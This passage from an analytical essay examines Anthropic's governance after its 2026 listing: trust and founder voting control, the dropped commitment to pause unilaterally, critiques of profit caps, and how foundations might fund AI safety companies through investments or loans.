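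The trust and the founders control different decisions. The founders elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. If another company offered to buy Anthropic, the trust's directors could refuse the offer if they had their full majority and voted together. If they accepted, the founders could still defeat the sale in the shareholder vote. Public shareholders couldn't force a sale that either group opposed.

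Anthropic's employees also have votes. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described plans for an employee share class that would break ties on some issues. Anthropic confirmed in its October filing that these Class E shares vote only on limited matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the same filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In a dispute like the one at OpenAI, where staff had to threaten to resign to reverse a board decision, Anthropic's staff might be able to do so with a vote.

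The structure therefore protects Anthropic well against outside shareholders but less well against its founders. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Nasdaq rules exempt Anthropic from having a fully independent committee to nominate directors because the trust controls the board, and the company has put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. After the founders' share disappears, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a quick takeover harder.

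Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The IPO raised a record amount, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the offer price (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026), and closed the next day at $88.91.

A listing puts a daily price on the founders' decisions. Each of them owns about 240 million ordinary shares. If a delay for safety tests cut the price by 10% from $83, each would lose about

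240 million × $8.30 ≈ $2 billion

on paper, or $400 million after giving away the 80% they have pledged to charity. The pledge weakens the financial incentive but leaves a very large one in place. The trustees have no such stake.

### The dropped promise to pause

Anthropic's main safety policy once committed the company to slow down or stop, on its own if necessary, when it couldn't give enough assurance that the risks were under control. A revision led by Holden Karnofsky in February 2026 dropped the commitment to do so alone.

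The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a public statement on 18 November that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories, who include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported that the organisers also cited the dropped commitment. By 24 November they counted more than 1,000 signatures. The signatories don't agree on what Anthropic should do instead, because some want AI development to go faster.

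Amodei had already defended the policy change in October, in a reply to Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, saying that the company needed flexibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Amodei's broader strategy is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises standards across the industry by showing that careful development is possible. He thinks this works far better if the company has one of the leading models. He admitted some mistakes on other matters and listed decisions that had cost Anthropic business, including strong filters against help with biological weapons, support for California's AI safety law and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies.

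A pause by one company might achieve little if its rivals overtook it. But that reasoning would justify continuing at almost any level of danger as long as one competitor also continued. Most investors would also want the company to continue, which makes the argument hard for outsiders to judge. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, Anthropic's main business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to competitors if this fails. It supports slowing down only through an industry-wide agreement.

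None of the five legal devices prevented the change. They determine who makes decisions, but the promise to pause was a company policy that management and the board could revise. The trust's directors became a majority only two months later, and Anthropic has not restored the commitment since. An outsider could have enforced the promise only if Anthropic had put it into a contract or a government had written it into law.

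### Testing Weiss's argument

Weiss is sceptical of these structures even when everyone involved acts in good faith. To be worth encouraging, a structure must change what a company does without driving away so much money and talent that society loses more than it gains. Weiss thinks most versions would fail one of these tests. The histories of two companies can show where the argument is strong, though the article doesn't claim that they can prove it.

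Its best-supported part concerns informal control. Venture investors with few votes can still demand a change of plan before funding the next round. Cloud companies can do the same before supplying more computing power, and a famous founder can threaten to leave. The five days between Sam Altman's firing and his return to OpenAI in November 2023 closely fit this description.

Anthropic's suppliers have some of the same influence. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, but Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Zinner notes that Google bought $10 billion of shares at the time of the listing, leaving Anthropic able to request another $10 billion in financing, down from $20 billion. The chip company Broadcom supplies equipment, offers loans to help pay for it and has bought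 about $1 billion of shares.

Yet investors could not easily leave Anthropic short of cash now, because the listing raised its cash from $131 billion to roughly $248 billion. Its promise to buy about $800 billion of computing, more than three times that amount, is a harder constraint. Anthropic needs to keep growing to pay for it, and a long safety delay would threaten that growth even if no shareholder complained.

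Weiss's criticism of profit caps also applies to OpenAI. Large technology companies often invest to get early access to a product or to sell their own services, and a cap on shares doesn't limit those gains. Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion, with returns capped at 20 times its investment, and also sells the start-up $10 billion of computing a year at a 20% profit margin. It makes $2 billion a year on those sales, or $20 billion in ten years, as much as the cap allows it to make on its shares.

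A cap can even make investors less patient. Imagine that a stake is worth $80 million if the company releases a model now, and that the cap is $100 million. A year of further tests would leave the stake worth either $200 million or $40 million, with equal chances. Without the cap, waiting is worth

(200 + 40) ÷ 2 = $120 million

on average, so the investor would agree to wait. With the cap, the better result pays only $100 million, the average falls to $70 million, and the investor prefers an immediate release. This problem arises only when the stake is already close to the cap, so it was probably rare under OpenAI's early limit of 100 times.

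Outsiders may also lack the knowledge to use their power well. In October 2026, Anthropic's four trustees were the head of a global health organisation, the head of the think tank CNAS, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees could hire technical advisers, but they would still depend on the company to tell them about a problem in time.

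The argument is weaker on the value of formal rights. A charity's legal control of OpenAI failed in a five-day crisis, but it allowed the attorneys general to press the company in 2025, during a year-long negotiation. Without that control, the public campaign would have had much less to defend, and the foundation might not own a quarter of OpenAI today.

Anthropic's trust has never publicly opposed the founders on a major decision. The two sides may agree, the trustees may persuade management in private, or they may not be trying to influence it. A large enough majority of investors can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Weiss would expect the trustees to give way in a serious conflict, but nobody outside the company has seen one yet.

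Anthropic hasn't suffered the predicted loss of investment. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public benefit status might lead some investors to pay less for its shares, but Anthropic then completed the largest listing ever. Weiss accepts that a few companies with exceptional bargaining power can get unusual terms. Smaller start-ups may find it harder. By one count, Delaware public benefit corporations received only 707 investments between 2013 and 2019, compared with about 50,000 venture investments overall. The form was rare, but that may be because few founders asked for it.

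### Investment by a foundation

Some of the pressure on a safety company comes from investors who need a large return by a fixed date. A charitable foundation doesn't need such a return, and can lend the company money or buy equity in it through a program-related investment. US tax law requires the investment's main purpose to be charitable, and profit can't be a significant aim. The investment counts towards a private foundation's required 5% payout. If the money comes back, the foundation normally has to spend it on charity again.

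Fewer than 1% of private foundations make such an investment in a given year, according to Anderson and Brown (2026) in *A grant isn't always the right tool*. They blame this partly on an exaggerated fear of legal work. For AI safety, the need to show a charitable purpose may be a real obstacle. A foundation could more easily justify shares in a company that builds public tests for dangerous models than in one that sells security software to banks.

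Suppose a foundation has $10 million for a young company's safety research. It can make a grant, provided it supervises the spending, or it can buy a 20% stake in preferred shares. In the middle case below, the company raises no more money and the foundation gets its $10 million back before other shareholders are paid. In the last case, three later share sales have diluted its stake to 10.24%.

| What happens to the company | Assumed chance | Returned from grant | Returned from investment | Value today of the return |
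|---|---|---|---|---|
| It fails | 60% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| It survives and sells for $30m after 7 years | 30% | $0 | $10m | $7.1m |
| It succeeds and sells for $500m after 10 years | 10% | $0 | $51.2m | $31.4m |

The last column assumes that the foundation could otherwise earn 5% a year. On average, the investment brings back

0.3 × $7.1 million + 0.1 × $31.4 million ≈ $5.3 million.

The foundation therefore gives up about $4.7 million on average, compared with $10 million for the grant. A venture fund would refuse these odds because it would expect to lose almost half its money. If the foundation gave its shares to an unrelated charity, as Coefficient Giving now does, the return would still do some good but wouldn't pay for more safety research.

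The investment costs less than the grant, but at these prices it does more good per dollar only if the need to sell products cuts the public value of the research by less than about 53%. A grant can require the company to publish its results, so some of the work remains useful even if the company fails. A shareholder can negotiate for the same condition, or for a veto over dropping it, but later investors may insist on removing it.

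That margin shrinks if the foundation thinks the next few years are decisive, because money that returns after ten years may come too late. If the foundation discounts future money at 30% a year, dividing by 1.3 for each year it has to wait, the expected return is worth $850,000 today. The grant is then the better choice if commercial pressure reduces the public value of the research by as little as 9%.

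A loan avoids the need for a sale. If the foundation lends $10 million for five years at 2% a year, with all the interest due at the end, it gets back about $11 million whether the company just survives or becomes very valuable. It loses the full $10 million if the company fails with no assets. Loans suit organisations with predictable income, such as a testing company that must pay staff for months before a government settles its bill. They are a poor fit for theoretical research, because a lab with nothing to sell would need a grant to repay the loan.
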